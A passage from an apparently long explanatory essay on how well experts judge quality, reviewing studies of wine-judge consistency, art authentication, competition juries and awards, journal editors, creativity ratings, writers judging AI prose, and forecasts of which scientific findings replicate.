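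A judge who chose between no medal, bronze, silver and gold at random, each equally often, would give three glasses of one wine the same award one time in 16. Nearly half the time, the judge would give one glass gold and another bronze or nothing. The real judges matched their own scores hardly more often than this random judge would, but they made large mistakes much less often. Most probably had a rough idea of how good a wine was and missed by one medal. The comparison is approximate because real judges don't give every award equally often. A judge who gave nearly everything silver would also look consistent, which is the problem the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index addresses.

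Judges were more consistent about wines they disliked. It may be easier to recognize a fault, such as a smell of vinegar, than to tell which of two good wines is better.

A later paper, *How Expert are “Expert” Wine Judges?* (Hodgson, 2009), proposed a minimum standard of consistency, a weighted kappa of 0.7. Weighted kappa measures agreement, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, and counts large differences more heavily than small ones. In each of two studies, fewer than 30 per cent of the judges met the standard. The threshold is a matter of choice, and even the judges who reached it may just have been lucky. Leonard Mlodinow reported in the Wall Street Journal in 2009 that the most consistent judges in one year of Hodgson's tests were about average in other years.

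### Gold in one competition, nothing in another

Hodgson (2009) also compared the results of 13 American competitions with more than 4,000 wines. Of the 2,440 wines that entered more than three competitions, 47 per cent won gold at least once, but 84 per cent of those received no award in another competition. Winning gold in one competition did not make a wine more likely to win gold in another. Awarding medals at random would give similar results. If five competitions each gave gold to a random eighth of their entries, about 49 per cent of the wines entered in all five would win at least one.

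One organizer called the findings "hogwash", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Findings of wine contest study hard for critics to swallow*. The findings don't prove that judges were guessing, since the panels may have had different tastes, like Diederich's essay readers. Winemakers probably also enter their better wines, and small errors matter more when the wines are similar. Either way, a shopper can learn very little from a gold medal about how another panel would rate the wine.

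In 2012, Robert Ashton reviewed earlier studies of experienced wine judges. On average, a judge's repeated ratings of the same wines correlated at about 0.5, and ratings by different judges correlated at about 0.33. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of four such judges' ratings would have a reliability of about 0.67.

In *Stochastic error and biases remain in blind wine ratings*, Bodington (2023) found that correlations between judges' ratings at the 2019 California State Fair were mostly between 0.3 and 0.7. He concluded that blind ratings are noisy and biased but not merely random. However, the judges' forms listed each wine's grape variety, vintage, alcohol and sugar, so some of their agreement may have come from that information. Ashton (2014) showed that information about a wine can influence judges, who rated New Jersey wines higher when told they were from California and Californian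 wines lower when told they were from New Jersey.

### Price and preference in blind tastings

In *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?* (2008), Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues had 506 volunteers rate 523 wines from "bad" to "great". The tasters knew only each wine's colour. Bottles cost between $1.65 and $150, though most cost $15 or less. About 12 per cent of the tasters had some training, such as a sommelier course.

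If one wine costs ten times as much as another, untrained tasters are predicted to rate it four points lower on a 100-point scale, and trained tasters seven points higher. The difference between the groups is statistically significant, but the trained tasters' preference for expensive wine is not, by the usual standard. Both effects are small, and price and training together accounted for only about half a per cent of the variation in ratings.

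Price is also a questionable measure of quality. Goldstein and colleagues cite research showing that the critic Robert Parker's ratings raised the prices of Bordeaux wines. If experts influence prices, trained tasters who prefer expensive wines may just have learned to like what other experts like. The researchers also couldn't tell whether training had changed people's taste or had attracted people who already tasted wine differently.

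In an experiment by Roman Weil, tasters had to pick the odd one out of three glasses. The glasses held two wines that differed only in vintage, and Parker had rated one vintage far higher than the other. Tasters picked the right glass 41 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 33 per cent. Those who picked correctly preferred the vintage Parker rated higher only about half the time.

This last result is less damning than it sounds. If 12 per cent of people could taste the difference and the rest guessed, about 41 per cent would pick the right glass. Most of those would be lucky guessers, so their preferences are weak evidence about people who can tell the wines apart.

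### White wine dyed red

The best-known experiment on wine tasting is in Morrot, Brochet and Dubourdieu's (2001) *The Color of Odors*. At the University of Bordeaux, 54 oenology students compared a white wine with a red one. Each student listed words for the smells and said which wine had more of each. A week later, the students received two glasses of the white wine, one of them dyed red, and repeated the comparison using their own lists. They mostly gave the dyed wine the words they had used for the red, such as "blackcurrant" and "cherry", rather than the ones they had used for the white, such as "honey".

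The students had to decide which glass smelled more strongly of each thing, even when the glasses smelled the same. Colour was the only obvious difference, so they may have used it to settle ties. *How to transform the odor of a white wine* (Twistel, Von Castell and Oberfeld-Twistel, 2022) avoided this by asking people to rate the strength of each smell. People still smelled more red-wine odours in a white wine dyed red. They also noticed faint red-wine odours in the white wine when it was in black glasses. The researchers suggest the red colour may draw attention to smells that are really there.

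The dye may also have had a faint taste. Morrot and colleagues asked 50 other people to distinguish the dyed wine from the undyed wine in opaque glasses, and they succeeded in 120 of 300 attempts. Guessing would give about 100 successes, and would give 120 or more only about once in a hundred such tests, but the researchers concluded that the tasters couldn't tell the wines apart. A faint taste of dye wouldn't explain why people smelled cherries, though.

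*Resolving the apparent paradox of multisensory expertise* (Bortolotti, Palumbo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the experiment did not compare experts with novices, though people often cite it as proof that wine experts are easy to fool. The paper discusses a study by Wang and Spence that did make this comparison. In that study, 168 people described a white wine, a rosé, and the same white wine dyed to look like the rosé. When experienced tasters smelled the wines, their descriptions of the dyed wine and the rosé had a similarity of 0.89, compared with 0.59 for beginners. But experienced tasters were also better at telling the real white from the real rosé.

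Bortolotti and colleagues explain this by noting that a taster can normally infer something about a wine's smell from its colour, so someone who has learned this connection will do better with ordinary wines and worse with doctored ones. They concede that the evidence is weak, partly because the beginners found all the wines rather similar.

### What trained tasters do better

Experience doesn't help with every task. In *The odor of colors*, wine experts and novices smelled 18 wines in dark glasses and sorted them into red, white and rosé. Both groups could identify the reds and the whites but not the rosés, and the experts did no better than the novices.

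On other tasks, experts do have an advantage. According to *Quality-space theory in olfaction*, they are better than novices at telling odours apart and at recognizing odours they have smelled before, though they can't detect fainter odours than novices can. *Assessing the influence of music on wine perception among wine professionals* also finds no evidence that experts are more sensitive to smells in wine, and suggests that they differ in how they think about and describe wine. *An fMRI study on the influence of sommeliers' expertise* cites experiments in which experts could match wines to descriptions that they or other experts had written earlier, but novices' descriptions didn't allow such matching.

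People can improve at judging food and drink by tasting them, without having to make them. *How we learn to like* (Hong, 2025) describes a study in which people who had trouble telling beers apart got better at it with repeated exposure. In another study, Indonesians tried a spinach dish made with different versions of doenjang, a Korean soybean paste. At first they liked all the versions about equally, but after four exposures they could say which went best with the dish.

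Practice at tasting therefore builds some skill, but mainly at telling wines apart and describing them. This doesn't contradict Hodgson's results, because a judge may know exactly how two wines differ and still not know which deserves the higher score.

### How experts decide who painted a picture

An art authenticator doesn't have to say how good a painting is, only who painted it. That question has a right answer, though often nobody alive knows it. Experts use three main kinds of evidence:

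| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The connoisseur's eye | The brushwork and composition resemble the artist's accepted works | A pupil or forger may paint the same way, and some accepted works may be wrong |
| Ownership records | Somebody owned a matching picture in the artist's lifetime | The records may have gaps, describe a copy or be forged |
| Laboratory tests | A material is too recent for the artist to have used it | Old materials don't show who used them |

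In the nineteenth century, the Italian critic Giovanni Morelli tried to make attributing paintings more systematic. He compared details such as ears and fingernails, which he thought artists painted out of habit and imitators overlooked. The method requires close knowledge of paintings but no ability to paint.

Records and tests can expose mistakes that authenticators miss by eye, but forgers can prepare for them. In the 1980s and 1990s, John Drewe planted false documents in British art archives to give John Myatt's forgeries a history.

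### Van Meegeren's Vermeers

The Dutch forger Han van Meegeren tried to make his paintings pass both visual inspection and laboratory tests. In the 1930s he painted *Christ at Emmaus* on a seventeenth-century canvas with pigments that Vermeer could have used. Alcohol softens fresh oil paint, so he mixed his paint with a synthetic resin and baked the picture to harden it. He also rolled the canvas to produce cracks.

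In 1937 Abraham Bredius, a leading expert on Dutch painting, declared van Meegeren's forgery a masterpiece by Vermeer, and a museum in Rotterdam bought it. Some scholars already suspected that Vermeer had painted more religious pictures than anyone had found. Like the dyed wine, the forgery was most persuasive to people who knew what to expect. It also made van Meegeren's next forgeries easier to accept, because experts could compare them with this fake Vermeer.

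An agent of the art dealer Joseph Duveen saw *Christ at Emmaus* in 1937 and reported that it was a "rotten fake". But the experts who accepted it prevailed until 1945, when the Dutch authorities arrested van Meegeren for selling another supposed Vermeer to Hermann Göring. He confessed to forging it and painted another fake Vermeer in front of witnesses. Chemists found the resin in his pictures, but one Belgian expert still insisted that *Christ at Emmaus* was genuine. In 1968, radioactivity measurements confirmed that the lead in its white paint was modern.

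### How many Rembrandts there are

Rembrandt's many pupils, whom he taught to paint like him, make his work harder to authenticate than forgers do. In 1935 Bredius published a catalogue of more than 600 Rembrandt paintings. Horst Gerson accepted about 420 in the late 1960s. The Rembrandt Research Project, a Dutch team that began work in 1968, then rejected many more.

The Rembrandt Research Project team originally sorted pictures into those by Rembrandt, those by others and those it couldn't decide about. Laboratory tests often didn't help, because most of the doubtful pictures came from Rembrandt's time and many from his workshop. Four of the five original members left in 1993. The fifth, Ernst van de Wetering, allowed for more variety in Rembrandt's style, and in 2014 he attributed to Rembrandt about 70 pictures that earlier scholars had rejected. His final list had about 340 pictures.

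Since Bredius accepted at least 260 more paintings than van de Wetering, at least one of them must have been wrong about many pictures. Van de Wetering's later list draws on more evidence, but it may be too short if Rembrandt sometimes painted badly, or too long if one of his pupils sometimes painted very well.

### Abstract paintings by artists, children and animals

Researchers can test anyone's judgement of paintings whose makers are known. In *Seeing the Mind Behind the Art* (2011), Angelina Hawley-Dolan and Ellen Winner paired paintings by abstract expressionists with similar-looking ones by children, chimpanzees, monkeys and elephants. They asked 72 students which painting in each pair they liked more and which was better.

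Students chose the professional's painting over the child's more often than chance, roughly 60 to 70 per cent of the time. They still did so when the researchers swapped the labels to credit the child's painting to an artist. Art students liked the professional works more often than psychology students did, but were no more likely to judge them to be better. Training in making art therefore gave them no clear advantage at this task.

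Unlike authenticators, the students didn't have to tell one artist from another. The study also assumes that a professional's painting is better than a child's, which may not be true of every pair. But people who couldn't have painted the professional works could usually tell that somebody had planned them.

### Attribution by machine

Computer programs can now compare brushstrokes and faces across thousands of images. In January 2023, researchers at the universities of Bradford and Nottingham used face recognition on the de Brécy Tondo, a disputed painting of the Virgin and Child. They found a 97 per cent similarity between its Madonna and the one in Raphael's *Sistine Madonna*, and concluded that Raphael had very probably painted both. Later that year, the Swiss company Art Recognition analysed the painting with its own program and reported an 85 per cent probability that it was not by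 Raphael.

The two figures measure different things. A careful copy would also have a very similar face, so 97 per cent similarity doesn't mean a 97 per cent chance that Raphael painted the picture. The second program gave an independent check, but the disagreement doesn't show which program was wrong.

Developers can test a program on paintings they left out of its training, but art historians decided which of those paintings were by Raphael, so the program may score well by repeating their mistakes. A high score can also mislead when genuine pictures are rare. If one in a hundred pictures that owners submit is genuine, and a program correctly classifies 98 per cent of both genuine and other pictures, about two-thirds of the pictures it accepts will not be genuine.

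### Judges who never find out

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argue that people develop trustworthy intuitions only in fields that have regular patterns and provide the feedback needed to learn them. A taster who guesses a wine's grape variety and then reads the label gets such feedback within seconds. A competition judge who gives the wine a silver medal may learn what the other judges thought, but can't look up whether silver was right. This may be why practice seems to improve people's ability to tell wines apart more than it improves the consistency of their scores. Telling judges when they have scored the same wine differently might make them more consistent, though not necessarily more accurate.

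Art authenticators get even less feedback than wine judges. Van Meegeren confessed to forging *Christ at Emmaus* eight years after Bredius endorsed it, and less than a year before Bredius died. Feedback is also uneven, because chemical analysis may expose a forgery that an expert accepted, but an expert who rejects a genuine picture may never learn of the mistake.

We can't use famous forgeries to work out how often experts are wrong. An expert who has accepted ten known forgeries might have judged 40 pictures or 4,000. Forgeries that experts rejected immediately seldom become famous, and undetected ones still hang in museums under the wrong artist's name. To estimate an error rate, researchers would have to show experts a mixture of genuine and imitation works with well-documented makers. But experts would already recognize many of the genuine ones.

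## Critics, juries and editors compared with later reception

Art authenticators may never learn whether they were right, but researchers can check some judgements years later. They compare the verdict a critic, jury or editor gave when a work was new with the work's later sales, citations or reputation.

Comparing verdicts with later reception has two weaknesses. First, a verdict can cause the success it seems to predict. A pianist who wins a famous competition will get more concerts because of the prize, even if the jury chose the winner at random. Second, success may not measure quality. A novel can stay in print because schools assign it, and a paper in a crowded field can collect more citations than a better paper in a small one.

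### A competition with a random running order

Prizewinners usually do well afterwards, but they may have been better to begin with. In *Expert opinion and compensation* (2003), Ginsburgh and van Ours found a way to separate the effect of the prize from that of ability at the Queen Elisabeth piano competition in Belgium. Twelve finalists play there, two per evening, in an order that the organizers draw by lot before the competition starts. Each finalist has one week to learn a concerto written for the occasion, which is also new to the jury.

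The data cover 132 finalists in eleven competitions between 1952 and 1991. Pianists who played on the first evening, or first on any evening, were less likely to rank near the top. Ginsburgh (2003) summarizes this work in *Awards, Success and Aesthetic Quality in the Arts* and suggests that the judges became less severe as they got used to the concerto.

The playing order is drawn at random, so it doesn't depend on talent. If pianists who drew a bad slot also had worse careers, their lower ranking was probably the reason. Suppose playing first lowers a pianist's ranking by two places on average, and critics later rate these pianists 5 points lower. Each lost place then lowers the rating by 2.5 points. Economists call this an instrumental-variable estimate, with the draw as the instrument.

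In the study, twelve critics gave each pianist up to 4 points, for a maximum of 48. Pianists who finished one place higher received about 1.5 more points. The instrumental-variable estimate of the effect of one place was 2.4 points. Finishing higher also got pianists into more record catalogues.

If the jury had ranked the finalists by talent, and talent had helped their careers, the first figure should have been larger than the second, because it would combine the effects of talent and ranking. The first figure was smaller, but the second is imprecise and could plausibly be anywhere from 1.0 to 3.7. The researchers also used the pianists' gender as an instrumental variable, but gender isn't random and may affect careers directly.

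Ginsburgh concludes that the jury probably didn't rank the finalists by talent. The running order shows that luck influenced the ranking, but talent may have influenced it too. The study also can't show how well the jury chose the twelve finalists from about 85 entrants. *Efficiency and inefficiency in the ranking in competitions* (2001) likewise found strong evidence of bias in the competition's piano and violin rankings from 1956 to 1999.

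### Juries and audiences

Some music competitions also let the audience award a prize by vote. Asmat, Borowiecki and Law, in *Assessing the Opinions of Experts and Non-Experts*, compared the choices of juries and audiences in 370 competitions between 1979 and 2021. The two chose the same musician almost 40 per cent of the time, and the rate ranged from 27 per cent for pianists to 75 per cent for conductors. If each had picked at random among six finalists, they would have agreed 17 per cent of the time.

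Winning first prize did not predict success in later competitions, while winning the audience prize sometimes did. *Crowd wisdom*, WU Vienna's own account of the study, leaves out the "sometimes" and overstates the result by saying that audiences outperform juries at predicting success. A musician who has just won a major first prize has less reason to enter another competition, or may enter only harder ones, and either would make the jury's choice look worse. Later competitions also have juries, so the measure of success depends on the same kind of judgement that is being tested.

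Some evidence suggests that juries were less impartial than audiences. After the researchers allowed for experience and past success, women were about four percentage points less likely than men to win first prize, and musicians from the host country were eight points less likely than foreigners. Neither sex nor being from the host country made a difference to the audience prize. Asmat and colleagues point out that individual quirks average out in an audience of hundreds, while one juror with strong opinions can decide a jury's result. An audience may therefore judge better than a jury even if its members are individually worse judges than the jurors.

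*Expert judgment versus public opinion* (Haan, Dijkstra and Dijkstra, 2003) found that factors unrelated to quality influenced the results of national finals of the Eurovision Song Contest less when experts judged than when the public did.

### Oscars and Booker Prizes

Ginsburgh tested whether awards identify work that lasts by comparing the Oscars for best picture from 1950 to 1980 with three late-1990s lists of the greatest films. Of the 31 winners, 20 were on at least one list and eight were on all three. In 18 of the 31 years, the Academy passed over the film that now has the best reputation. In 1952 it chose *The Greatest Show on Earth*, which is on none of the lists, and didn't nominate *Singin' in the Rain*, which is on all of them.

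Ginsburgh considers this a poor record, but it looks better when the winners are compared with the other films in his sample. All 559 films were prominent enough to have earned a nomination, a place on a list or high box-office takings. Of the Oscar winners, 65 per cent were on at least one list, compared with only about 11 per cent of the other films. The Academy also chose the year's best-regarded film 13 times, whereas picking one of the five nominees at random would have found it about six times at most.

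Some of this success may be circular, since people who compile lists of great films are more likely to have seen the Oscar winners, though Ginsburgh sees no particular reason why decades-old awards should influence the compilers. The Golden Globes did worse, with 45 of 65 winners on none of the lists, but they have to pick more films because they give separate awards to dramas and comedies. *Film awards as indicators of cinematic creativity and achievement* found strong agreement among seven sets of awards across 1,132 films, but the judges may have agreed because they shared the tastes of their time.

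Ginsburgh took the novels that won or were shortlisted for the Booker Prize from 1969 to 1982 and counted how many editions of each came out between 11 and 20 years later. Three of the 14 winners had more editions than any other book on their shortlist, two tied for first place, and nine had fewer than at least one other book. With about five books on each list, choosing the winners at random would have given a similar result.

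The judges may still have been able to recognize a good novel. They had already selected the shortlist from all the novels entered, and Ginsburgh accepts that winners might have looked better if compared with ordinary books. Like the finalists in a piano competition, shortlisted novels may be so close in quality that even a good judge can hardly separate them. Ginsburgh suggests that juries could name five nominees without choosing a winner.

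### Whether film critics influence audiences or predict them

Films with good reviews tend to earn more. To find out why, Jehoshua Eliashberg and Steven Shugan looked in 1997 at when the money came in. If critics persuade people to see a film, reviews should matter most in the first weeks, when they are fresh and few people have heard about the film from friends. If critics merely share the public's taste, reviews should match takings better later, once word has spread.

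In 1997 Eliashberg and Shugan found that film reviews correlated with later and total box-office takings but not significantly with early ones, so critics appeared to predict success more than they caused it. But advertising and the number of cinemas largely determine a film's takings in its first weeks, which could hide some of the critics' influence. In 2003 Basuroy, Chatterjee and Ravid found that reviews correlated with takings throughout the first eight weeks, and concluded that critics both influence and predict a film's success.

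Either way, a critic who correctly calls a popular film bad counts as a poor predictor in these studies.

### Editors and academic committees

Journal editors have to decide quickly which papers deserve attention. In 2015, Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals. Of these, 808 were eventually published, either there or elsewhere.

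Accepted papers can gain citations just from appearing in a famous journal, so the rejected papers provide a fairer test. Those that editors rejected without review later received fewer citations than those that reviewers had read. Papers with lower reviewer scores also received fewer. Reviewers' scores therefore carry some information about later impact, even though reviewers miss most of the errors that researchers plant in papers. Reviewers' comments may also have helped authors improve the reviewed papers.

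The study is better known for finding that the journals had rejected the 14 most cited papers in its sample, 12 of them without review. Such journals accept fewer than one paper in ten, and a lottery that accepted one in ten would have rejected all 14 nearly a quarter of the time. The result shows that editors weren't good at spotting the most influential papers, but not that they were worse than chance.

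Italy's system for qualifying professors provides something close to an experiment on whether better researchers are better judges of research. To become an associate or full professor at an Italian public university, a candidate must first obtain a national qualification from a committee of five. The ministry draws the members by lot from eligible professors who volunteer. *Top Researchers on Scientific Committees* (Makany and Zinovyeva, 2026) uses the 2012 round, with about 59,000 applications, to compare committees that happened to get well-published members with committees that didn't.

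Replacing an average member with one whose publication record was one standard deviation stronger lowered the share of candidates who qualified by 1.5 percentage points, from 37 per cent. Those who qualified as associate professors were about one percentage point more likely to become full professors within ten years (the average was 17 per cent). Their work also received more citations, while the work of rejected candidates received fewer. If better-published members had merely been stricter, they would have rejected some better candidates, and the rejected group would have done better too.

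The career benefit of the qualification can't explain the difference, because all the successful candidates received the same one, whichever committee they had. This is some of the best evidence that better producers are better judges. The effect is small, but every committee member had already met a minimum standard of research, so a comparison with weak researchers might show a larger effect.

Using citations as the criterion may favour the well-published members, however, because they gave more weight to publishing in influential journals, and citations measure much the same thing. The lottery assigned professors to committees at random, but their research skill was not randomly assigned, so well-published professors may judge better for some other reason, such as keeping up with their field. Part of the effect came from their colleagues, who wrote longer reports and adopted similar standards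 when serving with well-published members.

### Poets, engineers and students

Most later outcomes take years to arrive, so many studies compare laypeople's judgments with experts'. In *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique* (Kaufman, Baer and colleagues, 2008), 205 students wrote very short science-fiction poems in ten minutes. Ten published poets and 106 other students then rated the poems' creativity. The two groups' average ratings correlated at only 0.22.

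The inconsistency of individual students' ratings doesn't explain the low correlation. The average rating of all 106 students had a reliability of 0.94, and correcting for random error in both groups' ratings would raise the correlation only to about 0.24. The students shared preferences that were largely different from the poets'.

The same researchers and others have made this comparison for other kinds of work. In *Furious Activity vs. Understanding* (2013), Kaufman, Baer and colleagues added an intermediate group of people who had some experience but were not recognized as experts.

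| Work | Intermediate group | Experts' correlation with novices | Experts' correlation with intermediate group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | – | 0.22 | – |
| Films | Users of a film website | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| Short stories | English teachers, trainee teachers and students of creativity | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Mousetrap designs | First-year engineering students | 0.29 | 0.52 |

Skill in the field seems to matter more for judging poems than for judging stories. This may be because nearly everyone grows up with stories, while few people read much poetry. Talent and interest may make up for some of the missing experience. In an earlier study, gifted school pupils who were keen on writing agreed with experts about as closely on poems (0.78) as on stories (0.77).

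Psychology students agreed with professional engineers about how well a mousetrap would do its job (0.79) as closely as engineering students did (0.78). Neither group agreed much with the engineers about whether a design opened up new perspectives. People can judge whether a trap would work by imagining a mouse walking into it, but to see what a design might lead to, they have to know what other engineers have tried.

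Kaufman and colleagues conclude that engineering may require more expertise to judge than creative writing does. This is little more than a guess, because a correlation of 0.52 across only five mousetraps is compatible with a true value anywhere from −0.67 to 0.96. As in the humour study, the experts' ratings serve as the standard, although researchers could check them here by testing the mousetraps on mice.

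### Writers and lay readers on AI prose

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, compared how trained writers and lay readers judged writing by people and by AI. They asked 28 writers, nearly all from postgraduate creative writing programmes, to imitate well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. Three language models from 2024 did the same. The writers and 131 lay readers then read pairs of passages and chose the better one in each, without being told who had written them. No writer judged their own work.

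| How the models learned the author's style | Writers preferred the human passage | Lay readers preferred the human passage |
|---|---|---|
| From 20 sample passages in the prompt | 82.7% | 44.0% |
| From further training on the author's books (one model) | 37.8% | 31.1% |

With 150 pairs, 44 per cent is close enough to half that lay readers may have had no preference, although the paper's abstract says they consistently preferred AI writing. Lay readers agreed with one another only slightly better than chance, while the writers agreed moderately well. Lay readers mostly praised passages for being clear and easy to follow. One complained about the long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, though long sentences are a well-known feature of his style.

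The writers' skill made a large difference in the first comparison and hardly any in the second. Chakrabarty and Dhillon suggest that the extra training removed the clichés and awkward phrases that had helped writers recognize AI prose. If so, the writers may have been better at spotting these faults than at ranking passages without them.

Alternatively, the trained model may simply have written better. The writers would then have recognized work above the level of their own group, which should be impossible if people can judge only what they can produce. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, because it measures quality only by the preferences of the people whose judgement is in question.

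## Laypeople and researchers predicting which findings will replicate

Judgments of scientific findings can sometimes be checked against an independent standard, unlike readers' choices between human and AI prose. One such standard is replication, in which researchers test the same hypothesis again with new data. In a direct replication, they also keep the design and analysis very similar to the original study's. They usually count a replication as successful if the new effect is statistically significant and in the same direction as the original.

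Neither the person predicting a replication nor the original study's author controls the outcome. Predicting that a study will replicate doesn't change what the new participants do, whereas winning a prize can help a pianist's career. The result is also often known within months.

Replication still has limits as a criterion. A real effect can fail to appear the second time by chance, and a direct replication may repeat the original study's mistakes. For example, a study might find that pupils who eat breakfast get better marks and conclude that breakfast improves marks. The pattern may replicate perfectly even if the real cause is family income, because replication tests whether a result recurs and leaves open whether the conclusion follows from it.

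### Laypeople and 27 studies

In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020) tested people without a doctorate in psychology. They recruited 138 first-year psychology students, 36 people through social media, and 83 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They kept 233 of the 257 participants and excluded the rest, mainly for failing an attention check.

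Participants read short, plain descriptions of 27 well-known social-science studies. In one study, people who had just read a passage of literary fiction were better at recognizing emotions from pictures of eyes than people who had read non-fiction. Participants said whether they thought each study would replicate and how confident they were.

Of the participants, 123 saw only the descriptions. The other 110 also saw the strength of the original evidence, expressed as a Bayes factor and a label such as "moderate evidence". A Bayes factor of 4 means the data are four times as likely if the effect exists as if it doesn't.

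Participants were right 59 per cent of the time when they had only the description, and 67 per cent when they also had the strength of the evidence. Guessing at random would give 50 per cent, and always answering "yes" would give 52 per cent, since 14 of the 27 studies had replicated. Both results are clearly better than guessing, but 59 per cent is only about two more correct answers out of 27 than always answering "yes".

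The group's combined judgement was more useful. The researchers ranked the studies by participants' average confidence. Nine of the top ten had replicated, as had five of the next 13 and none of the bottom four. This ranking combines both groups of participants, so it partly reflects the Bayes factors. But the four studies that people with only the descriptions doubted most also failed to replicate.

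*To Believe or Not to Believe* (Hoogeveen, 2022), which contains the thesis version of the study, reports the correlation between participants' average confidence and the size of the effect in the replication. It was 0.61 for people who saw only the descriptions and 0.77 for those who also saw the evidence. The Bayes factors alone had a correlation of 0.62 with effect size. The average judgment of people who had read only a short description was therefore about as informative as the original statistics, and people who had both did better. But the researchers had already assessed the evidence for them, and Hoogeveen accepts that some participants may have taken their answers straight from the Bayes factor.

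Participants were also too optimistic, expecting about 75 per cent of the studies to replicate, according to *What Does It Mean If the Public is Decent at Predicting Replication?* (2020), an interview with the researchers in Social Science Space. Hoogeveen suggests that without this bias their accuracy might rise to 62 per cent with descriptions alone and 74 per cent with evidence. This seems too hopeful, because those figures measure how often someone could pick the replicable study out of a pair, which is easier than judging one study on its own. They correspond to a d′ of about 0.4 and 0.9, so an unbiased judge of single studies would be right about 59 and 68 per cent of the time, only slightly more often than the participants were.

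### Researchers' surveys and markets

Researchers have predicted replications in surveys and in prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if a study replicates and nothing if it doesn't. If a contract costs 30 cents, someone who thinks the study has a 50 per cent chance of replicating will expect to gain 20 cents by buying it. Buying pushes the price up, so the final price can serve as the group's estimate of the probability that the study will replicate.

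Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015), in *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, gave psychology researchers $100 each to trade on whether 44 studies from leading psychology journals would replicate. Other teams completed 41 of the replications, and 16 succeeded. If a price above 50 cents counts as a prediction of success, the market was right 71 per cent of the time. The average answer in a survey before trading was right 58 per cent of the time, slightly less than the 61 per cent that always predicting failure would have achieved.

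Giving more weight to people who rated themselves as experts on a study's topic reduced the survey's accuracy to 50 per cent. This may be weak evidence about real expertise, since people often misjudge their own.

Researchers also predicted the results of two later projects, from which Hoogeveen and colleagues took their 27 studies. In one, Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated experiments published in *Nature* and *Science*. The other, Many Labs 2, repeated psychology studies in many laboratories. The table compares the forecasts' scores with the score for always giving the same answer, whichever answer scores higher.

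| Forecasters | Share of studies that replicated | Same answer every time | Typical individual | Group's combined answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople, description only | 52% | 52% | 59% | – |
| Laypeople, description and evidence | 52% | 52% | 67% | – |
| Researchers, Dreber's survey | 39% | 61% | – | 58% |
| Researchers, Many Labs 2 | about 50% | about 50% | 65% | 67% |
| Researchers, Camerer's project | 62% | 62% | 72% | 86% |

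The closest comparison is between the laypeople's 67 per cent and the individual researchers' 65 and 72 per cent, but even these groups judged different sets of studies. The laypeople's set included 17 studies from Camerer's project, of which 12 had replicated, and ten from Many Labs 2, of which only two had. Comparing the laypeople's 59 per cent with the 86 per cent in the last row would be unfair, because the 86 per cent combines the judgements of researchers who saw statistics that the typical layperson behind the 59 per cent did not. Testing whether training helps would require giving laypeople and researchers the same studies and information.

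Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting replicability*, pooled four projects and found that prediction markets were right about 73 per cent of 103 replications. Replication Index's *Predicting Replication Outcomes* (2021) shows that the markets were more reliable when they predicted failure (right 28 times out of 31) than when they predicted success (47 out of 72). They identified only 28 of the 53 studies that failed to replicate.

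In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues used market prices to choose which of 41 online experiments to repeat. Of the 12 studies with the highest prices, ten replicated, compared with four of the 12 with the lowest. The difference is large, but the design leaves out nearly all the studies with mid-range prices, where predictions are hardest.

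The most recent results are weaker. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) reports forecasts from 2019 and 2020 about classic studies in social psychology and decision making. Forecasters could read the original articles and the replication plans. The predicted replication rate was 70 per cent in the markets and 65 per cent in the survey, but only 57 per cent of the studies replicated. The correlation with outcomes was 0.43 for market prices and 0.26 for survey answers, compared with 0.58 and 0.56 in the pooled data from Gordon and colleagues. With only 28 studies, the lower correlations may be due to chance. Chandrashekar and colleagues conclude that forecasts can supplement replications but can't replace them.

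### Professors and online workers forecast the same experiment

DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, avoided unequal comparisons by having everyone forecast the same experiment. Online workers pressed two keyboard keys as quickly as they could, under different incentives such as extra pay or the knowledge that others would see their score. The forecasters estimated how hard people would work under each of 15 incentives. They included 208 academic experts on decision making, along with doctoral students, undergraduates, business students and online workers.

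The experts' forecasts were closer to the actual results than the non-experts' forecasts. But the experts were no better at putting the incentives in order. As with the graded grammar tests, small errors and a correct order don't always go together. Suppose Ines and Jack predict the number of key presses under three incentives:

| | Incentive A | Incentive B | Incentive C | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
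| Actual result | 1,500 | 1,900 | 2,100 | – |
| Ines | 1,600 | 2,050 | 2,000 | 117 |
| Jack | 900 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 633 |

Ines's estimates of how many times people can press a key are much more accurate than Jack's, which are far off, but she wrongly expects B to work better than C. Jack gets the order right, so he would be more useful to an employer choosing the best incentive. Ines would be more useful for budgeting for the resulting work.

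The average of the experts' forecasts was more accurate than 96 per cent of individual forecasts. Experts with more citations or a higher academic rank did no better than the others in this study, nor did experts from any particular field. The comparison was among established academics, so it doesn't measure what the first few years of training contribute.

### Why plausibility works

The people in Hoogeveen's study who saw only the descriptions knew nothing about sample sizes or statistical results. They probably judged each claim by how likely it sounded, which is sensible because surprising claims replicate less often.

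Suppose researchers test 400 plausible hypotheses, half of which are true, and 400 surprising ones, of which one in 20 is true. Suppose also that a study detects a true effect half the time and, when there is no effect, reports one 5 per cent of the time.

| | Plausible hypotheses | Surprising hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| True effects detected | 100 | 10 |
| False effects reported | 10 | 19 |
| Share of reported effects that are true | 91% | 34% |

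Suppose a journal publishes equal numbers of plausible and surprising findings, and replications always reveal the truth. Someone who predicts success for every plausible finding and failure for every surprising one will be right 78 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for someone who always predicts success. The first person can score well without knowing anything about research methods, but cannot tell the ten true surprising findings from the 19 false ones.

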